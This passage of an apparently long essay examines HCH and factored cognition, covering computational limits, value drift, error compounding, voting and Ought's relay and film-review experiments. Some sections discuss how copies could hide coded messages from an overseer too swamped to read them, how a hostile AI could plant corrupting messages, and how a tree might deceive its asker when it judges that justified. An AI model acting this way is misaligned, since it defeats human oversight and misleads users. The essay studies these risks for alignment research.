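This is a favourable example, because each addition is small and easy to check. As the book grows, people will be able to read a smaller and smaller share of it. Hugh can read far less in a day than an engineering student reads in a degree, and he has no time for exercises, so later pages have to be usable by people who have not read the earlier ones. He might follow a page's instructions to divide the speed he needs by the speed of the exhaust and look up the result in a table. He can do this without knowing why it works, but he probably won't notice if the table is wrong. A wrong page in a shared memory can mislead everyone who opens it, whereas a wrong answer in weak HCH can mislead only the people above whoever gave it.

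Engineers also test their engines, which is awkward in Ought's version because Hugh can go back to an earlier point in a conversation, but nobody can undo an engine test. Ought suggests a special kind of reference for dealing with the outside world. Only one person can hold it at a time, and he uses it up by sending a message.

Weak HCH could also build up a book, in the notes of Zhu's relay. Zhu's doubt about the rocket is hard to reconcile with his claim that weak HCH could do the mental work of the whole United States economy, which includes designing rockets. The relay should be able to design one too if notes can carry what engineers learn, and if they can't, a shared memory made of notes won't be enough either. The clear advantage of shared memory is that people can use a page that nobody knew to send them.

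### What each version can compute

We can also compare the two versions by replacing Hugh with a simple, fast algorithm. "Fast" means that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of problems that such an algorithm can solve on its own.

If the number of levels in the tree is limited in the same way, a plain question tree can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, however long it takes. A single computer can do the work of the whole tree by finishing each branch before it starts the next. It needs to store only the notes of the current node and the chain of nodes above it, because every other node has answered or not started. For cousin_it's tree of 1.1 billion people, that means ten sets of notes. Conversely, a tree can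 work out who wins any game with a limited number of moves, as in the chess example, and every problem in PSPACE can be rewritten as such a game.

HCH has no limit on levels, and extra levels help. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Hubinger proved that weak HCH can solve every problem in PSPACE by simulating a computer through a step-by-step chain of questions, like the one in Christiano's essay on considered judgment. Each node has to fit the computer's whole memory in the question it passes on, which limits how much memory the computer can use.

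Hubinger removed this limit in a follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*. A node asks what was in one place in memory at one step, instead of passing on the whole memory. To learn what is there at step 5,000, the person at that node asks about that place and the state of the machine at step 4,999, then applies the program's rule. The copies who receive these questions ask about step 4,998, and so on back to the start, which everyone knows. The questions stay short even when the computation is enormous, because a step number as large as 10^100 has only 101 digits. Weak HCH can therefore solve every problem in EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows exponentially with a fixed power of n. It can do no more than that if questions must stay short and every chain of questions must end, because a single computer could work through all the possible short questions in exponential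 time.

The method is wasteful because nearly all of the people in the tree answer questions that someone else has already answered. The number of people at least doubles with each step of the computation, so 1,000 steps would need more than 10^300 people. There are only about a million different questions, so about a million people would be enough if the tree stored each answer and reused it. Ought describes such a store but sets it aside on the grounds that it saves labour without changing what the tree could do in principle.

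In Hubinger's version of strong HCH, messages can contain references, which he also calls pointers, to text of any length, and that text can contain further references. A person can pass on a reference to a million-item list without reading the list, or open only the part they need. This lets the tree simulate a computer by representing its memory as a chain of cells, each with references to its neighbours. Each person reads the current cell, replaces its symbol, moves one cell to the left or right, and hands over to the next person. Their work takes no longer when the memory is huge. Strong HCH can therefore run any program and solve every problem in R, the class of problems for which some program always finishes with the right answer. Ought describes the same construction. References to unread text are enough to make it work, without repeated conversations or a memory that everyone can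 write to.

### Why these results say little about Hugh

Hubinger's results show that there is a strategy the nodes could follow, given a program that solves the problem, but not that Hugh would find the program. Printing a proof of Fermat's last theorem is an easy problem in this theory because a program can have the proof built in, even though somebody has to find the proof first.

The theory also describes how the work grows as questions get longer, whereas Hugh has a day for every question. A person's limits don't match the theory's complexity classes. A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* pointed out that Hugh can solve small examples of a type of logic puzzle that is very hard in general, but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, although that problem is in P.

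The results also cannot show whether the tree or the long thinker is better. One person with a pencil and unlimited paper can run any program, given enough time. So could what Yudkowsky calls "an immortal dog that's been trained to operate a Turing machine". Zhu says that strong HCH avoids any limits that the structure of weak HCH places on thinking, because the nodes could carry out any computation. This is a good answer to the worry that the shape of the tree makes certain computations impossible, but it doesn't address Harth's objections, which are about what a person can learn and pass on in a short time.

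### Knowledge that nobody has

Strong HCH helps most with keeping and finding records. Findings can outlast the people who made them, and people in different branches can avoid repeating each other's work. It also helps with missing context, the one problem Harth thought strong HCH would solve. But each person still has only a short time, so Harth's alternating problem remains, and nobody can practise a skill for years.

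Zhu compares the people in strong HCH to ants in a colony, who carry out a thinking process that belongs to the colony as a whole. Real ants can find a short route to food by following and strengthening each other's scent trails, although no ant compares the routes. Similarly, the knowledge of how to build the rocket would be in the notes and the rules for using them, and no person would have it. Zhu was still somewhat confused about the details and wanted to see a fuller design. The details matter because Hugh's copies would have to invent their own rules, whereas the ants' rules evolved over millions of years as colonies with bad rules died out. The copies might not find out that their rules were bad until the rocket failed.

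Ought goes further in a scheme called meta-execution, where a person may work on a question without reading it. He might see only that it starts with word #2 and continues with words #3, and he can ask others to examine those parts. A whole tree of people makes each decision that one person would have made in an ordinary tree. This could protect people from misleading text, but it also leaves them understanding even less of what they are doing.

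A failure may go unnoticed when every step looks reasonable, so Ought suggests a command that turns the whole tree of questions and answers into a record that nodes can inspect. But the record of a large tree is too long for one person to read, so the inspection has to be divided up as well. Ought concedes that this may be circular. If people could reason well about the whole tree in small pieces, they could fix its faults, but they may not be able to reason that well until the faults are fixed.

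A project can succeed without anyone understanding all of it. No engineer understands every part of a rocket, and a company keeps much of its knowledge in documents. But real companies have specialists who have spent years on the engine or the guidance system and can tell when a rule in the handbook doesn't apply. In strong HCH, the person reading the handbook has had at most a day to learn the subject. The long thinker could spend ten years on engines and another ten on guidance. He would forget much of the first subject while studying the second, but he would probably relearn it from his notes faster than someone who had never known it.

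## Whether the tree or the long thinker stays closer to the person's values

After twenty years of work on rocket engines and guidance systems, the long thinker would know a great deal that Hugh doesn't, and he might also care about different things. In the 2021 thread on Cotra's proposal, Christiano said people presume that someone who thinks for a long time stays aligned with himself, meaning that he still wants what he wanted at the start. Christiano said this doesn't come "for free" with HCH, or with a person who somehow lived for 10,000 years.

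### How each could drift

Suppose Hugh cares about his family more than anything else, and he asks how much of his money he should give away. After thirty years of reflection, the long thinker decides that favouring his own children is a prejudice. When he reviews this decision thirty years later, he has lived by it for half of his time thinking. He may have been right to change, since reflection is supposed to change people's minds. But if he made a mistake, there is no one who still holds his old view and could notice it.

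Everyone in the tree starts with the values Hugh had at the outset, and a person rarely stops caring about his children within a day. But those values can get lost as people pass the work on. Suppose Hugh asks a copy which charities do the most good. The copy asks another to rank diseases by the cost of treating them, and people further down compare prices without knowing why. The final answer may then take no account of Hugh's family, even though nobody's values have changed.

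Zhu's relay has both problems. Each person starts as the original Hugh but spends his morning reading notes. If the notes contain an argument that can change Hugh's values in an hour, it will change them again every day.

In *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, Zhu suggests that some people may have passed a threshold of rationality beyond which they will reach only correct conclusions, however long they think, provided nobody tries to manipulate them. A century of reflection would be safe for a long thinker like that. But Zhu offers no way to tell who has passed the threshold, and people who haven't may be sure that they have.

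### Why each person thinks only briefly

If long reflection can change a person's values, short turns seem safer. In October 2019, a commenter tested this idea by imagining a model that answers any question as an average person would after a chosen amount of thinking time. The operator could choose ten minutes or 1,000 days. The commenter asked whether anyone would still have a reason to build a tree of ten-minute answers.

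Another commenter replied that the time limit is normally there to save money. Researchers might need a billion examples of people answering questions to train such a model, which would take about 57,000 years of eight-hour days at ten minutes each, or 2.7 billion years at 1,000 days each. A turn only has to be long enough for someone to do useful work after reading his brief.

On this account, the safety benefit comes mainly from each person honestly trying only to answer the question he received, without hiding messages in his answer. If people could pass coded messages, they could continue a secret project over as many turns as they liked, despite the time limit. In 2018, Vaniver thought Christiano hoped to build a large aligned system by joining small aligned pieces. By 2019, Vaniver instead understood the hope to be that each piece only answers its question, and that all messages are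 in plain English where the operator can see them.

But the operator could not read them all. The answers in cousin_it's tree alone come to 2.2 trillion words, which would take one person about 50,000 years to read. He could check a random sample or follow up anything that looked odd, but he might miss a plan spread over many innocent-looking messages.

The first commenter suggested that the model might simulate a brain moment by moment, so that running it for 1,000 days would just repeat the same steps more often. The second commenter thought the 1,000-day setting might be unreliable, because people who work on one problem for months may get into states of mind that never occur in the first ten minutes, and the model has no examples of those states. The commenter compared this to fitting a curve, which works only where there are data points. Arithmetic is different, because a long multiplication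 repeats the same steps as a short one. The two commenters agreed that the issue was whether anything happens in 1,000 days of thought that doesn't happen in a much shorter time. Nobody has data on people who think for centuries, so a machine meant to give the long thinker's answer would be extrapolating even further.

Zhu describes one case in which limiting thinking time is a safety measure. When training begins, researchers can restrict how long an AI assistant reflects on each answer, so that it is too weak to do anything dangerous that its overseer wouldn't recognise. But this is a precaution against an AI system that nobody yet has reason to trust, whereas Hugh's copies start out with his values.

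### Why good intentions may not be enough

William Saunders described three ways to picture the person at each node and thought the most natural one misleads people about why HCH might be safe.

In this picture, the person is Bob, a worker hired through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. He receives a question, asks other workers like him a few questions, and writes an answer. Bob means well, he thinks the way people think, and others can read what he writes. Saunders thinks this may help the whole tree reason in a human way and respect human values, but is not enough to ensure it. As the tree grows, people like Bob might hand control to an unsafe process, on purpose or by accident. For example, they might each carry out a harmless-looking step of a program that none of them understands.

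In Saunders's next picture, a lookup table replaces Bob. A team of safety researchers led by Alice writes down 100 million questions that they claim cover all human reasoning. For each one, they list the subquestions to ask and write simple code that combines the answers. The tree then looks up each question in this table. People would trust it because of the team's expertise, proofs and tests. At ten minutes per entry, the table would take about 5,700 years of work, or nearly six years for a team of a thousand.

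A table that covered everything would probably be too large to write. In the third picture, Alice's team writes a manual on how to divide up questions safely, and Bob studies and follows it. The team has watched many people like Bob use the manual and knows what kinds of answer they give. Saunders compares this to translation. Nobody could list the German for every possible ten-word English sentence, but people can train a translator who can translate any of them.

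Saunders thinks the careful preparation by Alice's team could keep the tree safe as it grows, although he leaves open how much preparation it would need.

Wei Dai replied that the table and the manual also have a drawback. Some people liked Christiano's approach because the system would learn to reason in ways that people endorse, and so might cope with problems nobody had foreseen. If Bob only applies rules, researchers must again find and solve every critical problem of reasoning before they build the system. Saunders partly agreed, but said Bob could still notice a typing error in a question and answer what the person meant, whereas the table would fail unless the team had added a misspelt version. The team could also add a thousand checks for signs that something had gone wrong. Saunders thought this might be easier than designing a safe reasoner from first principles, but still tricky.

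Hugh has another reason to hesitate over the manual. The more closely his copies follow it, the less they use their own judgment and the more the answers depend on what Alice's team thought was right.

### How errors multiply

Honest people with a good manual still make mistakes. Suppose each person above the bottom level consults ten others and needs all ten answers to be right, and that even then he is right only 99% of the time. People on the bottom level consult nobody and are also right 99% of the time. An answer one level up depends on eleven people and is right only if none of them makes a mistake, which happens 0.99^11, or 90%, of the time. Two levels up, an answer depends on 111 people and is right 33% of the time. Three levels up, it depends on 1,111 people and is right about once in 70,000 times.

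The top answer in cousin_it's tree depends on 1.1 billion people. For that answer to have an even chance of being right, each person could make only about one mistake in 1.6 billion turns.

On many questions, mistakes do less harm. In Cotra's house search, a wrong comparison usually matters little, because the rejected house was only slightly better. If ten copies look for a proof and one finds it, the other nine failures do no harm, since anyone can check the proof. The long thinker takes at least as many steps over 3 million years as the tree does, and he also makes mistakes, but he has more chances to correct them. If a result from his first century contradicts one from his fifth, he can go back and find out which is wrong. In weak HCH, the person who made the mistake has already returned his answer and gone.

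### Repair by voting

Engineers make unreliable computers reliable by running each calculation three times and taking the majority result. Christiano proposed something similar for groups of agents in 2016 and called it reliability amplification. If each of three people is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³.

The first term covers the cases where exactly two are wrong, and the second covers the case where all three are. When ε is 1%, the majority is wrong about one time in 3,400.

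Voting greatly reduces errors in the tree, as long as people's mistakes are independent. If three people carry out every step and software counts the votes, an answer three levels up is right 72% of the time, instead of once in 70,000. With thirteen people on every step, even the top answer in cousin_it's tree would be right 98% of the time.

Hugh's copies don't make independent mistakes, because they have the same education and blind spots. A jury can have the same problem. Condorcet's jury theorem implies that a large jury is almost certain to reach the right verdict if each juror is right more often than not, but only if the jurors err independently. Adding jurors doesn't help when they have all heard the same misleading testimony.

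Suppose one in ten of Hugh's mistakes comes from a blind spot that all his copies share. Voting can remove only the other nine, so each step will still be wrong at least one time in a thousand, however many copies vote.

| Levels above the bottom | People whose step must be right | One person per step | Three independent voters per step | Any number of voters, with shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
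| 0 | 1 | 99% | 99.97% | at most 99.9% |
| 1 | 11 | 90% | 99.7% | at most 99% |
| 2 | 111 | 33% | 97% | at most 89% |
| 3 | 1,111 | 1 in 70,000 | 72% | at most 33% |
| 4 | 11,111 | practically never | 4% | at most 1 in 67,000 |

If the voters share blind spots, voting therefore gains the tree only about one level. The tree fails in the same way as one without voting, but about one level higher up.

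A commenter on Christiano's proposal pointed out that voting makes errors more likely on questions Hugh usually gets wrong. If he gets a certain kind of question wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three independent voters gets it wrong 65% of the time, and a larger group does worse still.

Counting votes also requires answers that can match, and three good plans for a moon landing will all be different. Christiano therefore had the three agents discuss the problem and each propose an action. They then vote on which proposals they approve of, and the group picks at random among those with the most approval. This works only if agents who mean well can recognise each other's good proposals. If 99 of 100 possible answers are good and nobody can tell which one is bad, the error rate stays at 1%. If a plan has several stages, the others must also understand it well enough to continue if the person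 who proposed it goes wrong. All this discussion takes time, which is scarce in a short turn.

Hugh could reduce shared mistakes by putting other people in the tree, such as an engineer or someone from another culture. But they would also bring their own values, so the result would no longer be simply what Hugh would conclude.

### Questions that mislead every copy

A shared blind spot is especially dangerous when a particular message exploits it. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano calls a message an attack if it makes its recipient stop cooperating with its sender. For example, a clever argument might convince the recipient to sabotage the group. Showing the argument to ten copies of him wouldn't help, because it would convince all of them.

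A philosophy student who wrote about HCH imagined a question containing a sound proof that whoever reads it will be tortured forever unless they give a certain answer. A reader of the essay expected the real danger to come from messages that look like ordinary human nature, only exaggerated, because those would be the most likely to last. A message that keeps spreading through the tree has to survive small changes, so people must be inclined to restore it when it gets garbled. Flashing lights that brainwash the viewer would not survive such changes well.

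Christiano's remedy is to break questions into simpler ones. He hopes that the simplest questions are all safe and that every other question can be broken down into these, so nobody has to read anything complicated enough to be corrupting. The group would then be harder to mislead than any of its members, and a group made up of such groups would be harder still to mislead.

To make this precise, Christiano measures a question's complexity by how rarely it would turn up if he thought up questions at random. "When did this happen?" is simpler than "Did this help cause the Great Depression?" because people might ask it while working on many other questions. Each subquestion must therefore leave out some of the original's information, and he calculates that if every question splits into 16, each part must leave out about five bits, enough to pick one possibility out of 32. He was sure this wasn't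 the right definition and expected someone to find a better one.

He also suggested a way to test whether simple questions are safe. One person who invents a question every 30 seconds, for 40 hours a week, would write about 200,000 a year, so ten people would write two million. He suspected that they would find dangerous questions 10 to 1,000 times as often by looking for them as by choosing questions at random. He therefore thought researchers could easily check the equivalent of 100 million random questions, the number he felt fairly safe relying on.

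Such a test provides little evidence about how the tree would fare against a determined enemy. Another reader of the student's essay pointed out that a hostile AI system outside the tree could search for a message that looks harmless but leads somebody inside to think of the dangerous question himself. The long thinker faces the same risk if he reads anything from outside. If he works alone with his notes, only his own arguments could lead him astray, but he could still come across a bad one over centuries of thinking.

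### Aims that change on the way down

People can also lose sight of a goal without reading anything harmful, even when everyone is trying to help. In Zhu's example, someone wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of assistants decides to do this by increasing the number of views. Another group, which doesn't know what the views are for, increases the number by counting each view three times.

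The FAQ raises the same worry about long chains of delegation. If someone asks an assistant to make sure things are going as planned, and the assistant asks another, and so on, the hundredth assistant may have an extremely distorted idea of what the first person cares about. Even if each person passes on a wish 99% of the time, it will survive 100 handovers only 37% of the time. Zhu agrees that this distortion would happen, but replies that people in the chain should pass on something simpler than a full account of anyone's values.

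That simpler thing is corrigibility. In Christiano's sense, a corrigible assistant is honest, volunteers useful information, follows instructions and helps people notice and correct mistakes, including the assistant's own. Zhu describes it as wanting to help while being extremely cautious about whether you really are helping. A corrigible assistant who receives a request for more views would ask what the views are for.

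Zhu reports two intuitions of Christiano's about why corrigibility might survive when detailed values don't. One is that corrigibility has a simple core, so an AI system could learn it easily. The other is that corrigibility corrects itself. Someone who is somewhat cautious about being helpful wants to find out where he is going wrong, and so becomes more cautious. Zhu compares this to people who care deeply about the truth and know they are biased. They look for their blind spots and get better at finding them over time.

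This self-correction takes time, so it supports the long thinker more than HCH. He can become more careful over the decades, but Hugh's copies all start their day as careful as Hugh, and they can share what they learn about being careful only in writing. In weak HCH, they can't ask the person above what the views are for. They can only list the possible meanings in their answer and hope that he has a question left. The pointers in strong HCH would solve this problem for anyone who realises he is in doubt.

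A group can also fail to be corrigible even if all its members are. Christiano gives the example of someone who asks what the user wants, receives a description of the user's values, and then asks which action is best according to that description. Each question seems harmless, but together they make the group pursue whatever the description says, including its mistakes, without checking back with the user. To avoid this, people in the tree would need not only good sense but also an understanding of which kinds of goal-seeking are dangerous, which Christiano regards as an unsolved theoretical problem. According to Zhu, Christiano also accepts that corrigibility may turn out to be unstable or impossible to learn safely, in which case he would be far more pessimistic about his whole approach.

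### Armstrong's criticism

Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, doubted that "preserving alignment" means anything. He was criticising iterated amplification, but most of his points apply equally to HCH. He argued that an agent is aligned only for certain tasks and at a certain level of power. A spam filter serves its user well as long as it doesn't influence which messages people send. Hugh may give a friend excellent mortgage advice, but that is little evidence of how he would plan the world's future with 3 million years of thinking to draw on.

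Armstrong also argued that people can't judge whether a small task is harmless without knowing the context. Suppose a driver is taking a good man to an important meeting and sees a pigeon on the road. Whether to brake depends on if the bird is one of the city's thousands of pigeons or the last male passenger pigeon. Someone low in the tree would need either the full context or instructions that cover every such choice. If everyone gets the full context, there is little point in dividing the work. Writing complete instructions is as hard as specifying human values, which HCH was supposed to avoid.

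He compared the person at the top to a king who depends on his ministers for information. By choosing what to include in their summaries, the ministers can lead him to almost any decision without lying. A bias they all share is enough to do this, even if they don't conspire. In HCH the ministers are copies of the king, so they share his biases, which he is badly placed to notice.

Even an honest summary could change what the king wants, since people's values are incomplete and partly contradictory. Armstrong feared that someone in this position would settle the contradictions more or less at random, depending on what he happened to think of. If he values friendship but never says clearly what it is, he might help create a world where it survives only as an empty ritual. Hugh has one day at the top of the tree to remember friendship, while the long thinker has centuries. But the long thinker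 also resolves some of his contradictions by accident, and each accidental resolution influences how he resolves later ones.

Wei Dai replied that corrigibility was central to Christiano's plan and that Armstrong had to take it into account. An AI system that learns slightly wrong values may have a reason to manipulate people into accepting them. A system that learns instead to help its user and leave him in control would probably have to be further off before it manipulated anyone. Wei Dai warned that this advantage might not be real. Armstrong had repeatedly tried and failed to make strong forms of corrigibility work. He also said that corrigibility would not resolve contradictions in people's values, but Christiano didn't see why it had to.

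Christiano's position makes sense for an assistant, who can leave such contradictions to the person he is helping. It is harder to defend when the question is what Hugh himself would value after long reflection, because then he has nobody else to ask. Armstrong was more hopeful about a limited version, in which people go through perhaps ten rounds of amplification and use the result to help work out how to specify human values.

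### When the person would choose to mislead

The philosophy student claimed that if the person HCH is modelled on wouldn't deliberately mislead anyone, HCH wouldn't either. A commenter disagreed, arguing that different means make sense when someone has different resources. A person with a trillion dollars might well do something he would never have done without it. HCH may keep Hugh's values, but it also gives him millions of years of thinking, so he may act in ways he never would have before.

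The commenter gave a deliberately contrived example in which Hugh is asked "What is the capital of France?" and knows that the world will end unless he answers "42". Hugh would write "42". If HCH worked as intended, it would too, failing to answer the question because it shared his values. In a more realistic case, someone asks HCH a question of minor importance, and the people in the tree discover something a thousand times more useful and tell the asker that instead. If they believed the asker was about to do something terrible and there was no time for honest persuasion, they might resort to deception.

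The student answered that researchers would first want a meek assistant, which works on whatever they ask even when they ask the wrong thing, and could then use it to design something better. The commenter had no objection to such an assistant, but saw no reason to expect HCH to be one. The argument for trusting HCH is that it does what the person would do. That argument does not cover cases where a system answers a question the person would refuse, so supporters of such a system need a separate argument for trusting it in those cases. Rules about what an answer may contain would not make the person more willing to stick to the question. If the rules forbade Hugh to write "42", he would look for a permitted answer that conveyed the same thing.

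The long thinker could also decide, after centuries of reflection, that people were better off not hearing the truth. With either the tree or the long thinker, it would be hard to tell whether the person's values had changed. People would normally take a lie as a sign of change, but the person might be lying because he still held his original values.

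## What experiments with divided work have found

Nobody can build HCH, but experimenters can give real people short turns and see how much they get done. Ought was involved in two such experiments that are documented in detail. In one, volunteers passed a whole problem from person to person, much as in Zhu's relay. In the other, each participant judged a single step of an argument without seeing the rest. Both tested whether people can do divided work at all, not whether their values are preserved in the process. Later experiments use language models, which are much easier to copy than people.

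### Programming in ten-minute turns

Between September and November 2018, 103 programmers volunteered to work on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a program. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, gives a simple example, which is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Anyone can list the six ways for 5, but there are more than 190 million for 100, so the solver has to find a way to count them without listing them all.

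The first player received the problem and spent ten minutes making notes in a shared document and writing code in a shared editor. Then a second player took over both, and so on, until somebody computed the right answer, which the website could confirm. One of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

The volunteers started 40 problems and solved four, but they had little time for each. They worked for 48 hours in total, or 288 turns, which comes to about seven turns and 72 minutes per problem. If a problem takes one person an hour, and relay players spend half of each ten-minute turn reading what the others have done, they would need twelve turns to finish. Only 25 of the 40 problems had chains of more than five people, so many relays ended before even a fairly efficient group could have succeeded.

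Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person. They had not rigorously compared the two, and players might have improved with practice. When a reader asked what the trial had taught them about factored cognition, Goldhaber replied that there wasn't much to conclude. The groups had struggled to solve the problems, but he couldn't tell whether the cause was the problems, the teams or the software.

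### What the players had to work with

The individual relays are more informative than the total. On one problem, Prize Strings, players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer. Seven people made good progress on another, Empty Chairs, but didn't finish it. On a third, the answer after 13 attempts was off by only 1 in the eighth decimal place.

The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours in total on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. In a step number, neighbouring digits differ by one, as in 45656, and a pandigital number contains every digit from 0 to 9. The players' program tracked which digits each number had used, but one line failed to record the first digit. The mistake was still there when the last player finished. Each player had ten minutes to understand the problem and the program and to search the program for faults.

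Someone who had spent seven hours on the program alone might also have missed the mistake, but he would at least have known what every line was for. In HCH, Hugh could look for the mistake by asking one copy to work out a small case by hand and another to run the program on it. Neither copy would need to understand the whole program. In the relay, every player inherited the entire problem instead of a smaller question like these, so the trial tested the relay argument much more directly than it tested the tree.

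One player commented that they sometimes found a ten-page document with no clear next step and spent the whole ten minutes reading it. The player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a small, self-contained job. In a problem about prime numbers, for example, the group needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a programmer can write in ten minutes without knowing what it is for. The player added that the work couldn't always be split this way, because finding a mistake often requires understanding both the problem and the code.

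As notes accumulate in a relay, reading them can soon take up a player's whole turn. Suppose the notes take two minutes to read at the start and half a minute longer after each turn. The seventeenth player then spends the whole ten-minute turn reading, and so does everyone after that. By this point the group has done 68 minutes of useful work, and adding players contributes nothing. The relay can continue if somebody shortens the notes while there is still time to read them, as long as nothing important is lost.

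The players began to mark up the notes with square brackets and crossings-out so that others could see which parts to skip. On one problem, they spent several turns tidying the document and listing next steps. A reader suggested that, every few turns, the notes should go to someone whose only job is to organise them. A player replied that people in at least one relay had had the same idea and written it into the document.

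More explanation doesn't always help the next person. Goldhaber and Evans mention *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* as related research. In that experiment, people could pass on only a limited account of how to use a tool, and passing on a theory of why the tool worked sometimes made the next person do worse. The experimenters speculated that people with a theory stopped trying things out too soon. If so, even complete notes from Hugh could lead his copies to give up on other approaches.

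The same player said the relay felt like returning to your own problem after a long break. One person thinking for a long time will often have this experience too, but can take a week to get back into a problem, while the players had ten minutes.

### Two readings of the relay

Wentworth used the trial as evidence in his 2022 argument against HCH. A participant had told him that the shared document was mostly useless, that people spent their turns catching up and repeated each other's work, and that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the document and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth remembered the turns as five minutes long but wasn't sure. He concluded that people had completely failed to divide the problems, as he would expect from watching real companies.

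He thought this account basically matched the published one. The two agree about long documents and lost time, but Goldhaber and Evans also describe players who built on earlier work, and they don't mention a lone solver. Each account may be true of different problems.

If one player solved the whole problem alone in some of the four successes, those successes don't support HCH. In a mixed group, each new player adds another chance of finding someone who can solve the problem at once. Copies of Hugh are all alike, so if he can't solve a problem in ten minutes, none of a million copies given the same problem can either.

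Shah had predicted the difficulty before anyone played, using a harder Project Euler problem as his example. The task is to find the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged to give exactly five cubes, counting the cube itself. The digits of 345³, which is 41,063,625, give three, because they can be rearranged into 384³ and 405³. Shah guessed that a relay of ten-minute turns would be more than 50 times slower than he was, and would need over 250 hours of work, or 1,500 people. He suspected that it would never succeed unless it included an expert who could solve the problem in one turn, though he admitted that he might be overlooking clever strategies that players would develop.

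He was more hopeful about problems that take one person 45 minutes. Even then, he thought the fifth player might ignore the first four, work out a method, and leave instructions for the others to turn into code. The participant later told Wentworth something similar. Shah said in 2022 that he would have been much more optimistic if turns had lasted 30 minutes.

The trial does little to settle the disagreement between Wentworth and Shah. Wentworth expected the relay to fail because he thinks people are bad at dividing problems. Shah expected it to struggle because ten minutes is very short and explaining things to other people is hard, but he still had hopes for a vast tree of copies who had practised a shared procedure. As he remembered it, Ought had also chosen the hardest cases to find out where factored cognition was weakest.

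### Judging an argument one step at a time

In its next documented experiment, Ought gave people a much easier job. They only had to assess small steps that someone else had prepared, not solve a problem or decide how to divide it. Ought wanted to know whether people who each see one step of an argument can together tell whether its conclusion is true (Ought 2020).

The arguments were about Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then supported the claim, true or false, with a few smaller claims, and supported each of those with short quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step.

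The judges never saw the review. Some saw the main claim and the smaller claims, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the smaller ones were. Others saw one smaller claim with its quotations and estimated how likely that claim was to be true, given the quotations. At least four people judged every step. The group accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

Judgments of the same step often differed widely, so Ought had to combine them to decide whether the step passed. One option is to take a low percentile of the judgments and pass the step if that figure is above some threshold. If four judges give a step 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, for example, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. Ought cared most about not accepting false claims. After seeing the data, it chose the percentile and threshold for each form of the argument that let through the most true claims while keeping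 at least 80% of the accepted claims true.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The main claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of an argument with smaller claims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Judges who saw only the main claim could not tell whether it was true, and when they had to guess, they got 20 of 51 right. Quotations helped, and the group that saw them accepted eleven claims, ten of which were true. However, it rejected 14 of the 24 true claims, and rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. Ought could not show that dividing the argument further, by adding a layer of smaller claims, worked better than quotations alone.

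The results also depended heavily on the settings. The 69% came from taking almost the lowest judgment for each step and requiring it to be above 23%. A typical argument had about four steps with seven or eight judges each, so a single sceptic among about thirty people could reject it. The group was right 59% of the time with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, and 55% of the time with the median and a threshold of 75%. Ought chose the best settings after seeing the answers, so a new set of reviews would probably have given a figure lower than 69%.

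### Why the judges went wrong

Most judges tended to believe what they read. Their average estimate was above 50% for most steps, including steps that supported claims the expert knew to be false. Ought examined nine false claims that passed under one of the less strict settings and found that the judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them.

In one case, the expert claimed that a film's reviewer was glad its political statement had spread around the world although China had banned it. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The smaller claims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics, described the political reaction to it, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. Together these seem to support the main claim, but none of them showed that the reviewer was excited because of the film's politics. The second expert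 could see this gap but was allowed to reply only with quotations, and no quotation could show that the evidence was missing from the review.

Another false claim was that a film is about a group of high-school activists. The quotations described them as "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", and a judge who sees only these words will naturally think of teenagers. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, which a reader of the whole review can learn from scattered remarks, such as one about a character who has finished college. The second expert could quote only about 200 characters of text to correct the impression. Sometimes 300 characters would have been enough, but in other cases the relevant context was spread over a 5,000-character review.

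This is a small-scale example of Harth's translation problem. The text was only a page long, and someone had read all of it and knew the answer, but the necessary context still didn't fit into the message.

True claims failed for a similar reason. A reviewer may show that a film is original by describing its scenes for two paragraphs, without ever calling it original. No single sentence is strong evidence, but the whole passage is. Ought expected larger trees to help, because experts would have more room to explain how the pieces fit together. It also suggested letting the second expert reply in his own words and making each step simpler, but had not tested any of these changes.

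When every step has to pass, a true claim is less likely to survive in a larger tree. If judges pass a sound step four times in five, an argument with four sound steps survives 41% of the time, which is about the share of true claims they accepted. Ought hoped eventually to use trees with five layers. If every claim rests on three smaller ones, such a tree has 121 steps, and judges would have to pass sound steps 99.4% of the time to give a true claim even a 50% chance. Smaller steps would be easier to judge, but they would have to be much easier for judges to reach that rate.

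The judges had a great advantage over people in HCH, because they did not have to find the right questions. Experts who had read the review chose how to divide every argument. The experiment therefore did not test the part of the job that Harth considers hardest, and its results on the rest were mixed.

### What Ought did next

In 2019, Ought was running experiments with Mosaic, software in which users build a tree of questions and each person sees only their own. Goldhaber and Evans thought the relay would matter less if this kind of division proved important. But experiments with people soon stopped appearing. Evans (2020), *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, announced the film-review results, and Wei Dai later asked in the comments whether they were the last. He didn't find them very conclusive, and he could find no sign of the further experiments Ought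 had talked about.

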